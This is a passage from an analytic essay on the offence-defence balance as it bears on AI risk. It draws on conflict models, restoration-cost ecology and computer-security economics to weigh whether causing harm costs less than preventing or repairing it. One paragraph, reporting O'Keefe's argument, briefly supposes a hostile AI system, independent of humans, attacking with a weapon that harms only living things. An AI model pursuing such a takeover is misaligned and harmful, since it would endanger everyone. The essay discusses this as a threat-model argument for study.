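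Better defence in one conflict can also help an attacker in another. In the essay's invented example, the lowland country builds impenetrable walls against invasion. A third country has never used its stock of biological weapons because the disease might spread back to its own people, and the walls remove that fear. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a protective technology need not make everyone safer.

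The Course Correct uses these examples to argue against people who hope to make AI and biotechnology safe mainly by speeding up protective inventions. The objection applies more strongly to rival governments than to criminals. As the essay accepts, a lone terrorist releasing a disease is always the attacker and the public is always the defender, so a single balance describes that case reasonably well.

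### What happens when both sides spend more

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can also change with the amount both sides spend, a complication Garfinkel and Dafoe examine in detail. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones illustrated the balance with an attacker who needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. If that 3:1 ratio held at every level of spending, $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. But it may not hold if the defender is building a wall along its border. A complete wall may be very hard to get past, but half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go through the gap. Doubling the spending on both sides could then turn a certain defeat into a successful defence.

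Garfinkel and Dafoe think something like this may have happened to France in 1940. France had fortified only part of its eastern border, and cost was a significant reason. Germany planned its invasion to exploit the gaps. If both sides had had twice as much money, the invasion might have gone considerably worse for Germany.

To describe such cases they use a contest success function, a formula that economists use to connect what each side invests with how the contest turns out:

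expected success of the attack = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Investment can mean money, forces or sacrifice, and success can mean, for example, square kilometres captured or the chance of winning. The function allows for partial success and luck, which a simple ratio for victory leaves out.

Two measures of the balance follow from the function. One fixes the level of success and asks what ratio of investments would produce it:

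ratio for success = D ÷ (the smallest A that reaches the chosen level of success)

A higher number means an easier attack. The other measure is how much success the attacker can expect at a fixed ratio of investments. These are general versions of the measures proposed by Glaser and Kaufmann and by Van Evera. Both can change as D grows.

#### An invasion

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates on a few points. To break through at a point, it needs more than a certain multiple of the defender's force there, and only a limited force can be used effectively at any one point.

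Suppose there are ten points, each with room for at most one unit of attacking force, and the attacker must outnumber the defender by more than two to one. With one unit on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 overcoming the defence, and gets 0.8 through. The amount that gets through is 1.2 with two or three units on each side, 0.8 with four, and zero with five. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, so the attacker would need more force than a point has room for.

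Growth in both armies therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A much more complicated 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same pattern.

#### Ten flaws in a piece of software

Their model of software works in a similar way. An attacker wants flaws that the defender doesn't know about, and the defender wants to find and fix flaws first. If the software has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is

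min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first part is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

A simplified version gives the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw. Suppose the software has ten flaws, each side finds each flaw with probability p, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use a particular flaw if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p). Its chance of holding at least one usable flaw out of ten is

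1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has at least one usable flaw | Expected number of usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 61% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 94% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 61% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 9.5% | 0.1 |

The expected numbers match Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula when each side spends 10p units of effort. The attacker is equally well off when both sides find 10 percent of the flaws and when both find 90 percent. Better search tools help the attacker as the share found rises from 10 to 50 percent, then help the defender as it rises from 50 to 99 percent, so evidence from only one of these ranges doesn't show which side better tools help in general.

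This also explains why some experts have thought it barely worthwhile for defenders to look for flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders find. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the defender's work removes only 10 percent of those the attacker has found, which is consistent with his argument, but that share rises to 99 percent if each side finds 99 percent.

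The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both sides search equally well. If the attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws and the defender 50 percent, the attacker almost certainly has a usable one (99.7 percent). With the abilities reversed, its chance is 40 percent.
- The two searches are independent. If both sides used the same tool and always found the same flaws, the attacker would never have a flaw that the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human searchers do, which would help defenders.
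- The defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. If half of those flaws stayed open, the attacker's chance in the last row would be 99.9 percent instead of 9.5.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the search, although most software in use keeps changing.
- There are few flaws. With 1,000 instead of ten, finding 99 percent of them still leaves the attacker about ten usable ones. To get its chance down to 9.5 percent, both sides would have to find 99.99 percent.
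- There is only one attacker. When everyone finds 10 percent, ten independent attackers are almost certain to have a usable flaw between them. When everyone finds 99 percent, the nine extra attackers make hardly any difference, because the defender has left so little to find.

How long the attacker's advantage lasts depends on how quickly searching gets harder. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left. If each unit instead halved the number still hidden, the first unit would find half of them, but finding 99 percent would take about 6.6 units. The overall pattern would be the same, but it would take much more effort to get from the point where the attacker does best to safety.

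#### Where the pattern fails

The invasion and the software search have four features in common, which together are enough to produce the pattern:

1. A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
2. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
3. Before that, the attacker can find gaps.
4. The attacker fails overall if it fails everywhere, and getting through at one point is enough for some success.

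Missile defence probably can't cover every point. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits. If ten missiles meet ten interceptors, two hit on average. If 100 meet 100, about 20 hit, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. To hold the average at two hits against 50 missiles, the defender needs two interceptors for each missile, or 100 in all. A fivefold increase in missiles therefore requires a tenfold increase in interceptors. A defence like this could pass Nitze's test at a small scale and fail it at a larger one.

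Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might be able to fill the air around a target. They leave attacks with diseases for later work. Their models cover only a single round, with no reinforcements or repeated attacks. They expect that adding more rounds would usually not change the pattern, but they have not studied this in depth.

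New technology can start a new kind of conflict or change what a given investment achieves. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it can also greatly increase how much each side invests, an effect they say people have neglected. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so AI could expand the search for software flaws far faster than any state could expand its army. Premise 2 could then be true of a piece of software in one year and false a few years later, even if the kinds of attack and defence stayed the same.

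### Does the balance ever change much?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that technology shifts the balance as much as all this suggests. He notes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet attackers have not taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year has varied enormously since 1400, but he sees almost no long-run trend, despite the move from swords to aircraft. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

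He tentatively explains this by pointing out that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also creates problems for the people who use it.

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law and policy, replied that deaths in war don't measure the balance. The balance concerns a particular pair of opponents, and a strong defence can make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. Changes in territory would be a better guide, and over the very long run the most powerful states have come to control far more land. O'Keefe also argued that a temporary advantage is enough for a catastrophe, because the conquered people still suffer even if their conquerors lose the advantage a century later.

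O'Keefe answers the point that attackers must defend themselves with an argument specific to AI. A hostile AI system that no longer needed people to run its machines could use a weapon that harms only living things, and would need little defence against it. The link between attack and defence that Tabarrok relies on would then no longer hold, but only for a system far more independent than one that a human criminal uses. O'Keefe had also argued that the worst wars were becoming deadlier, but he moved away from this view after a reader pointed out that a few huge wars account for so many of the deaths that an apparent rise could easily be chance.

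Judging the balance by how much damage people suffer can also mislead, because people don't put valuable things where they can't protect them. If encryption had never become strong, there would be little banking online, so thefts from online banks would still be a modest share of the economy. Tabarrok's evidence is good reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, but it is much weaker evidence about the cost of attack compared with defence.

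#### Defenders who adjust

Another argument for stability is that defenders respond to new threats, and the more an attack could destroy, the more it is worth spending to stop it. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, so presidents now travel in armoured cars and stand behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than the ships it saved.

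Critics object that this assumes an affordable countermeasure exists. Suppose the cheapest one costs $9 billion per carrier. If the navy buys it and loses no ships, the count of sunken carriers doesn't change, but the navy has spent 900,000 times as much as the attacker and may well decide to stop building carriers. Adjustment limits the damage, but the limit can be very high, and premise 2 is about the spending that the count leaves out.

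Defenders also need time to adjust. The Secret Service could respond to rifles over many years, after attacks that killed one person each. A defender can't learn in the same way from an attack that kills most of the population, or from new attacks that arrive faster than anyone can build protection against them.

### When a middling advantage is worst

Bressler and colleagues built a model in which making attack easier does not always leave everyone worse off. Two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, they stay at peace and need few arms, which is the best outcome. As attack gets easier, each has to buy more arms to deter the other, and eventually they go to war.

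In the model, once war is likely, making attack even easier can improve outcomes. An extra tank is most valuable when attackers and defenders are evenly matched. If whoever strikes first will almost certainly win, a slightly larger army makes little difference, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end faster, because fewer battles end in stalemate. Bressler and colleagues therefore find that a large offensive advantage is bad but an intermediate one can be worst, because states spend heavily on arms in peacetime and their wars are long and destructive.

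Bressler and colleagues see this pattern in Japan, where warlords fought for over a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. Around 1600, better organisation and new weapons let one side unify the country, and a long peace followed. But they warn against reading the result as a case for easy conquest, because states are still best off when defence is strong, and joining together voluntarily is better than conquest. Leaders have also often started wars they expected to be quick and then fought for years, as Germany did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941.

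In the model, neither state attacks if even a certain victory would bring it more losses than gains. Nuclear weapons may have this effect when each side can still retaliate after a first strike. This protection is much weaker against a terrorist who is willing to die.

In the model, the benefit of very easy attack depends on war having a winner. The victor takes over the loser, and neither has to pay for arms again. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't end the contest between hospitals and criminals, because someone else can try the next day. Making such attacks easier brings no lasting peace to offset the damage.

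## What it costs to restore a damaged ecosystem

Offence-defence theory does not cover repair, but ecologists have published its costs for hundreds of projects. People who lose a reef, a marsh or a forest often pay to restore it. Records of what they spent are the best available test of the claim in premise 2 that causing a harm costs less than undoing it.

### The price of a hectare

Bayraktarov, Saunders and colleagues (2016), in *The cost and feasibility of marine coastal restoration*, collected 954 observations from 235 studies of coral reefs, seagrass, saltmarshes, oyster reefs and mangroves. The median cost of restoring a hectare was about $80,000, and the average was about $1.6 million.

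The mean is 20 times the median because a few projects cost vastly more than the rest. If 100 one-hectare projects had this mean and median, they would cost $160 million in total, and the cheaper half would account for at most $4 million of it. The median is the cost of a typical project, but a government that budgeted for many such projects by multiplying the median by the number of hectares would run out of money very early.

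The true cost of a restoration project may be two to four times the reported cost. *Coral reef restoration* (Bayraktarov, 2017), a letter to a mailing list for coral researchers, explains that projects often leave out costs such as planning, permits, land, maintenance and monitoring. According to the University of Queensland (2016), where Bayraktarov worked, the same money can restore up to 30 times as much habitat in developing countries as in developed ones. Success often depended on the ecosystem, site and technique rather than the amount spent.

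Mangroves are the cheapest of these habitats to restore. *Implementation costs of restoring global mangrove forests* (Goto, Goñi and colleagues, 2025) models the cost worldwide using 249 projects in 25 countries. According to Rhett Butler of the environmental news site Mongabay, the median was $8,143 per hectare, and costs ranged from $9 to more than $700,000. Costs are low for abandoned shrimp ponds and high for eroded coasts. Restoring 1.1 million hectares would cost $10.7 billion, an average of $9,739 per hectare. This average is close to the median, probably because the model covers only one habitat and smooths out the most extreme projects.

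Other estimates for mangroves are much lower. *A meta-analysis of the ecological and economic outcomes of mangrove restoration* found a median of $1,097 per hectare. So even for the cheapest habitat to restore, the typical cost can differ sevenfold between samples.

Coral is at the other extreme. Mulà, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Restoration cannot be scaled up globally to save reefs from loss*, give a range of $6,000 to $143 million per hectare, depending on the site, the method and local wages. They cite an estimate that about 11,700 square kilometres of reef degraded between 2009 and 2018. Restoring a tenth of that area would cost over $1 billion at the lowest prices, nearly four times what the world invested in coral restoration over the past decade. At the highest prices it would cost $16.7 trillion. The higher figure is an upper bound, since it assumes that every hectare would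 cost as much as the most expensive one on record.

### How much comes back

Planting a hectare doesn't guarantee that it will be restored. In the 2016 review, median survival was about 65 percent for saltmarsh plants and corals but only 38 percent for seagrass, and most projects checked only within the first year or two. Survival can fall much lower after that. *Survivorship and growth in staghorn coral (Acropora cervicornis) outplanting projects* estimates that 15 to 40 percent of the corals planted in the Florida Keys survive for four years. Bayraktarov also considers survival a poor measure of success, because transplants can survive even if the reef doesn't regain its former functions.

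Restoration also fails when the cause of the damage remains. Mulà and colleagues report that 30 to 40 percent of coral projects fail, partly because of poor planning and continuing human pressure. Of the 299 restored sites they checked for heat, 57 percent had water hot enough to put corals at risk of bleaching within five years. Bleached corals have lost the algae that feed them, and many die.

Even an ecosystem that recovers completely provides less while it is recovering. Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, call this shortfall the recovery debt. On a graph of the number of birds in a forest over time, for example, it is the area between the undisturbed level and the recovering one. If the forest starts with 10 percent of its former birds and returns steadily to 100 percent over 40 years, it has 45 percent fewer birds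 than before on average, which is equivalent to having no birds for 18 years.

In data from 3,035 plots, recovering ecosystems had 46 to 51 percent fewer organisms than undisturbed ones, 27 to 33 percent less species diversity, and 31 to 42 percent less carbon and nitrogen cycling. These figures are averages over recovery periods that typically lasted one or two decades, so they don't show how much was still missing at the end.

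Moreno-Mateos and colleagues may have overestimated the debt by counting excesses as losses. In more than a third of the measurements, the damaged ecosystem at some point had more of what was being measured than the undisturbed one. Counting that as a loss makes sense for nitrogen in a polluted lake, but is less obviously right for a burst of young plants on cleared land.

*Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018) examined 400 studies of recovery from damage such as logging, mining and oil spills, and found that complete recovery was rare. When recovery began, the median measurement was 10 percent of its undisturbed level, and the median recovery rate was 2.9 percent a year. At a constant rate, full recovery would take about three decades, but recovery slowed over time.

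*Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, an older review of 240 studies, however, found that recovery can be much faster than the centuries or millennia some people had predicted, though forests take the longest. The two reviews can both be right, because an ecosystem can regain most of what it lost within decades and still never regain the rest.

### Protecting, restoring and clearing the same habitat

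A fair comparison of prevention and repair requires the costs of both in the same habitat. *Integrated spatial cost-benefit analysis of large-scale mangrove conservation and restoration in Indonesia* (2025) estimates that restoring mangroves costs $3,863 per hectare and protecting them costs $7.87 per hectare a year. At the study's discount rate of 5.5 percent, the present value of 30 years of protection is about $114 per hectare, so restoration costs about 34 times as much.

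This comparison leaves out the value of the land. In parts of Kalimantan, Sumatra, Java and Sulawesi, a hectare is worth more than $6,000 as farmland, and both protection and restoration mean giving that up. Adding $6,000 per hectare to both costs makes restoration only 1.6 times as expensive as protection. *Costs and Carbon Benefits of Mangrove Conservation and Restoration* (Jakovac, Latawiec and colleagues, 2020) also included the value of land and found a similarly small difference worldwide. Payments of $3 to $13 per tonne of carbon dioxide would be enough to conserve 90 percent of the remaining mangroves, and $4.50 to $18 would be enough to restore 90 percent of those already cleared.

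*Simple rules can guide whether land- or ocean-based conservation will best benefit* (Saunders, Bode and colleagues, 2017) estimates that restoring seagrass in Moreton Bay, Australia, costs $418,000 per hectare, with a 62 percent failure rate. Each successfully restored hectare therefore costs about $1.1 million. Protecting seagrass by installing boat moorings that don't drag chains across the seabed costs $131,000 per hectare.

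| Habitat and costs counted | Protecting one hectare | Restoring one hectare | Restoring ÷ protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian mangroves, work only | $114 | $3,863 | 34 |
| Indonesian mangroves, work plus land worth $6,000 | $6,114 | $9,863 | 1.6 |
| Australian seagrass, per hectare planted | $131,000 | $418,000 | 3.2 |
| Australian seagrass, per successful hectare | $131,000 | $1.1 million | 8.4 |

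Restoration costs more than protection in every row of the table. Yet when Saunders and colleagues modelled spending $50 million a year for 30 years, restoration produced more seagrass than protection did, because new moorings could protect only 8.8 percent of the seagrass and much of that would have survived anyway.

Protecting a hectare saves it only if it would otherwise have been lost. If the chance of loss is 10 percent, saving one hectare requires protecting ten. For the seagrass, that costs $1.31 million, which is more than restoring one hectare would. Even if protection always works, at these prices it is cheaper per hectare saved only when the chance of loss is above about 12 percent. The Indonesian study avoids this problem by assuming that unprotected mangroves would disappear within 30 years and that every project succeeds, which favours protection.

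#### The price of clearing

Premise 2 also depends on the cost of destroying the hectare, which varies with the vegetation, the cost of labour and the method. Sofiyuddin, Suyanto and colleagues (2021) state in *Sustainable land preparation for farmer-managed lowland agriculture in Indonesia* that fire is generally the most cost-effective way to clear land there. *Fire use*, a review of land clearing for large plantations, found that burning is cheaper than other methods in dense forest, but not where the vegetation is thin.

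These comparisons concern farms and plantations on land, so they can't be used to estimate the missing price for mangroves. They make it likely that destruction is cheaper than repair wherever fire works, because a fire can spread far beyond the land someone meant to clear at no extra cost to that person. But this is an inference, not a measured cost ratio.

People rarely clear land just to destroy what is there. They want a farm or a shrimp pond, and they profit if the land is worth more than it costs to clear. In that case, the ratio of restoration cost to clearing cost matters little. To stop them, a government has to remove the profit, and a slight increase in the cost of clearing may not do that.

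### Keeping invasive species out

Invasive species are organisms that people bring to a new region, where they spread and often do harm. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, added up the costs reported between 1960 and 2020, leaving out predictions and poorly documented figures. Keeping species out cost $2.8 billion. Managing those already there cost $72.7 billion, about 25 times as much, and the damage came to $1,130.6 billion.

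These figures are amounts spent, not prices for achieving the same result, so they don't show that prevention is 25 times cheaper than cure. Low spending on prevention may mean that it is cheap and works well, or that governments neglect it. Cuthbert and colleagues think neglect is at least part of the explanation, because damage has grown faster than spending on management. The records are also patchy. Only 24 countries reported any spending specifically on prevention, and a single Mexican programme on invasive fish accounts for much of the money spent on keeping out vertebrates.

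The evidence on delay is more direct, though still rough. On average, the first recorded management of an invasive species came 10.7 years after the first recorded damage. Cuthbert and colleagues fitted curves to worldwide damage and management spending, and estimated that this delay cost about $1.2 trillion compared with acting at once. In the same model, each dollar of management prevented $53.50 of damage. The European Commission's *Expenditure on preventing biological invasions is far below environmental damage costs* (2022) attributes this saving to prevention alone, but the estimate covers all management, including work on species that have already spread. Cuthbert and colleagues also pooled very different species and countries, and assumed that management was equally effective throughout.

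New Zealand officials removed a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport for about NZ$1.4 million. An established population would have caused at least NZ$318 million in damage a year. The removal was cheap because officials acted soon after the ants arrived, when there was still only one colony.

Nobody paid to bring the ants to Auckland, so the ratio of the response's cost to the cost of causing the harm would be infinite, even if the response had cost very little. The ratio is useful only when someone has to spend something to cause the harm.

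### When repair pays, and when it is almost free

Restoration often returns more than it costs. The meta-analysis that found the low median cost for mangroves also found benefits of 6.83 to 10.50 times the cost, depending on the discount rate. Failed projects don't produce these benefits, though, and Mongabay's *Mangrove restoration done right has clear economic ecological benefits* (2021) reports that the conventional method, planting seedlings in bulk, had failed more often than it had succeeded.

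*Mangrove restoration and coastal flood adaptation* (Tiggeloven, van Zelst and colleagues, 2026) counted only flood protection and still found benefits of three to six times the cost worldwide. But the benefits are concentrated where there is a lot to protect. In the scenario with less warming, restoration paid for itself in only 41 percent of the regions studied.

Averages are again misleading for the more expensive habitats, because a few very successful projects can produce a good average even if the typical one is a poor investment. *Spatial cost–benefit analysis of blue restoration and factors driving net benefits globally* (Stewart-Sinclair, Klein and colleagues, 2021) found that benefits averaged 87 times the cost for mangroves and four times for coral reefs. But the median cost of restoring coral was about 100 times the median yearly benefit, and coral projects took an average of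 79 years to pay for themselves, compared with 18 years for mangroves.

These returns refute the idea that repair is usually a waste of money, but they don't refute premise 2, because repair, like Costlow's interceptors, can be worth buying even at a cost ratio far above one.

Natural regrowth is a better counterexample. Jones and colleagues found that actively restoring ecosystems did not make recovery faster or more complete than simply ending the damage. Only 16 of their studies compared the two directly, and people may choose to restore the worst sites, which would make restoration look less effective than it is. Jones and colleagues still recommend trying natural recovery before paying for anything more. Mangrove experts have also stopped treating planting as the main method. *Priority questions for the next decade of blue carbon science* advises removing the causes of decline before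 any active restoration.

If a company pays to fell a forest and the trees grow back by themselves, undoing the damage takes less work than causing it. But regrowth depends on sources such as seeds in the soil, living trees nearby or animals that carry seeds. A small clearing inside a forest usually has all of these, while the middle of a vast clearing may have none. Even when the trees do grow back by themselves, the owner has to leave the land unused and everyone has to wait.

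### How far ecology is evidence about AI

None of these studies is about AI or includes capability thresholds, so they can't show whether AI systems learn to do harm before they learn to prevent or repair it. At most, they show what damage and repair cost in a field where people have tried to measure both.

The lesson about irreversible losses carries over from ecosystems to computer systems, and such losses can be easy to miss. A restored marsh can remain in worse condition than the original for decades while its owners count it as repaired. Similarly, a company may get all its computers running again after an attack but never win back the customers who stopped trusting it.

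Delays in repair add to the harm whenever a damaged system does less than it used to. A hospital that runs at half capacity for 20 days after a cyberattack loses as much treatment as one that closes for 10 days. Faster repair can therefore reduce the total harm as much as a weaker attack would.

The seagrass calculation also applies to prevention in general. If a precaution costs $100 and repair costs $5,000, buying the precaution for everyone is cheaper only if more than 2 percent of people would otherwise need the repair. AI could make prevention a better investment by making attacks more frequent, even if neither price changed.

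Ecological figures probably understate what it costs to prevent deliberate attacks, because ecosystems rarely face an opponent who wants them to fail. A criminal may search thousands of companies for the one with the weakest security, whereas hot water damages reefs without any such search. People who clear land are more like the criminal, because they can move to an unprotected forest when a government protects the one they wanted. But they want land, and will stop when clearing no longer pays.

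Estimates based on ecosystem restoration probably overstate the cost of repairing software, because nobody can copy a restored hectare. Goto and colleagues found that larger mangrove projects cost less per hectare, but each additional hectare still needs work. A software patch costs almost nothing to copy. Attackers can copy their tools just as cheaply, so copying doesn't always favour defence, but it does mean that the cost of repair no longer depends on the size of the damage.

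Restorers also learn slowly. Mangrove projects have become cheaper, but finding out whether a method works can take a decade, and the median coastal project lasts only about a year. A programmer or an AI system can test a patch within minutes and try again. The cost of restoring ecosystems is therefore a better guide to the cost of slow physical repairs, such as cleaning up poisoned land or rebuilding wrecked power stations, than to the cost of fixing software.

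## What computer security cost attackers and defenders before capable AI

Security researchers argued for premise 2, that causing a harm costs less than preventing or undoing it, long before AI systems could find flaws by themselves. They did so even though programmers can copy a repaired program for almost nothing, which might suggest that defence is cheap.

### A lone bug hunter

The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a contest over a program as large as Windows 2000. The program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

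There are so many bugs that a tester finds one every 1,000 hours, and Paddy finds one in a year. In Anderson's calculation, Brian finds 100,000 in that year but has only a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's. After ten years Brian will have found it, but by then Paddy will have nine more. The 100,000 bugs and the 10 percent chance are both ten times too high. At one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian would find 10,000 bugs in his 10 million hours of testing, which gives him a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's. He would need 100 million hours to get Anderson's results.

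The corrected numbers strengthen the argument. To be 99 percent sure of finding a particular bug, Brian, the defender, would need about 4.6 billion hours, which is 4.6 million times as long as Paddy, the attacker, needs to find any bug. Anderson concluded that attack is easier than defence.

Paddy has this advantage because the program has so many bugs. In the table below, bugs are easier to find in programs that have fewer of them, so Paddy still finds about one a year. Brian still has 10 million hours.

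| Bugs in the program | Average time to find a particular bug | Chance that Brian finds Paddy's bug within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion hours | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 million hours | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 million hours | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 million hours | Over 99.99% |

The argument therefore works only if there are a great many bugs, each so obscure that two people rarely find the same one.

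Anderson considered three things that might help Brian. First, perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need about 100 helpers, but Brian would be no more likely to find any particular bug. Second, a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, might remove a whole class of bugs. But removing half of all the bugs would only double Paddy's search time, and the compiler would have to remove 99 percent to make him search 100 times as long. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make it harder for other firms to write applications for their products.

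### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can test Anderson's assumption by counting how often a second person finds a flaw that someone already knows. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, did this in 2017 with a private collection of about 200 flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), conference slides that include Ablon's findings, outsiders found 5.7 percent of the flaws per year, and the average flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

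The rate of independent discovery depends heavily on the length of the period. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of an independent discovery was below 1 percent in the first 90 days, while 40 percent of the flaws in the collection became public over its lifetime. It notes that the collection is small and may be unusual.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found a higher rate, with 12.7 percent reported independently by more than one party. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier version gave a range of 15 to 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues then found that many of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting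 the same flaw twice.

Ablon and Bogart's figure is closer to what Paddy cares about, because it compares a private stock of flaws with what everyone else discovers. Herr and colleagues could count only reported flaws, so their data leave out any that attackers kept to themselves. If others have an independent 5.7 percent chance of discovering each flaw within a year, an attacker with ten flaws has a 56 percent chance of losing none in that time. Rates this low suggest that most software was still in the range where, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker benefits when both sides search better.

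But people don't search at random, which is how Paddy and Brian search. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for three years, and then two teams found it within days of each other. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Searchers probably learn the same techniques and look in the same places, so a defender who uses the attacker's methods should do better than Brian.

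Flaws can also run out. Anderson's *Economics* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. The rate at which people reported new flaws in its core fell over six years. That decline would be unlikely if the supply of flaws were as large as in Anderson's example. However, most software gets less attention than OpenBSD.

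### The weakest, the best or everyone together

Anderson's example has one defender, but most systems depend on many people. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each family maintains its own section of the flood wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so everyone's safety depends on the family that does the least work. He compared this with a city under missile attack, which is safe if a single defensive shot hits. Hal Varian, another economist, applied these two cases to computer systems and added a third, in which safety depends on everyone's combined effort.

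If three people put in one, four and seven units of effort, security is one in the weakest-link case, seven in the best-shot case and 12 in the total-effort case. An extra unit from the person who contributes least raises security in the weakest-link and total-effort cases but not in the best-shot case, while an extra unit from the person who contributes most doesn't raise it in the weakest-link case.

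Writing software is partly a weakest-link task, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, whereas testing depends more on total effort. Suppose each programmer has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw, and each tester has a 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw. With ten programmers, the program has an 82 percent chance of containing no serious flaw, but with 100 programmers the chance falls to 13 percent. Going from ten testers to 100 raises the chance of finding a given flaw from 65 percent to almost 100 percent. Anderson therefore advises hiring more testers and fewer but better programmers. By the early 2000s, Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers.

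The claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once depends on the defence being only as strong as its weakest link, as in a company where any employee's password opens the whole network. It applies much less well where each person's precautions protect only that person. A careful user then doesn't suffer because a neighbour is careless, though an attacker can still pick the easiest victims.

### Who pays when security fails

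Anderson thought that bad incentives caused at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty did. When American bank customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks became careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. A defender's spending can therefore be a poor guide to what good defence costs.

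The person who could stop an attack is often not the victim. Varian pointed out that computer owners might pay $100 for software to protect themselves, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon. He proposed making network operators pay the costs of such attacks when the traffic comes from their customers' machines, since the operators could press those customers to install protection.

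Attackers also benefited from software makers' commercial incentives to neglect security. In a race to dominate a market, companies did better by releasing a product early and fixing it later. Microsoft did this in the 1990s, until its customers became so annoyed that Bill Gates halted development and sent all the engineers on a course in secure programming. Later versions of Windows had fewer exploitable flaws, and those flaws didn't last as long.

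### How much protection is worth buying

Even a firm with good incentives should accept some risk, as Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in a 2002 paper on how much a firm should spend to protect its information. The firm should stop spending when another dollar of protection would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of formulas in which spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each dollar helps less than the one before. In both, the best amount to spend was never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect without the extra protection.

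Suppose a breach would cost a firm $1 million and has a 40 percent chance of happening if the firm does nothing. The expected loss is $400,000, so the firm should spend at most about $147,000. The best amount may be much lower. One simple formula of the kind Gordon and Loeb considered is

chance of a breach = 40% ÷ (1 + spending ÷ $25,000)

Here the firm does best by spending $75,000, which cuts the chance of a breach to 10 percent. The expected loss is then $100,000, for a total cost of $175,000. Spending another $25,000 would reduce the expected loss by only $20,000.

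The 37 percent limit depends on the formula and assumptions used. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that a different formula could justify spending up to half the expected loss, and that slightly looser assumptions could justify spending nearly all of it.

Gordon and Loeb's result explains why a sensible firm will still suffer breaches, so frequent breaches don't prove that prevention is unaffordable. The formula also shows how far a firm will underspend if it ignores its customers' losses. If the same breach would cost customers another $3 million, the best amount to spend for the firm and its customers together is $175,000, but the firm will still spend only $75,000. The result does not settle premise 2, because it leaves out what the attacker spends.

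### What criminals earn and everyone else spends

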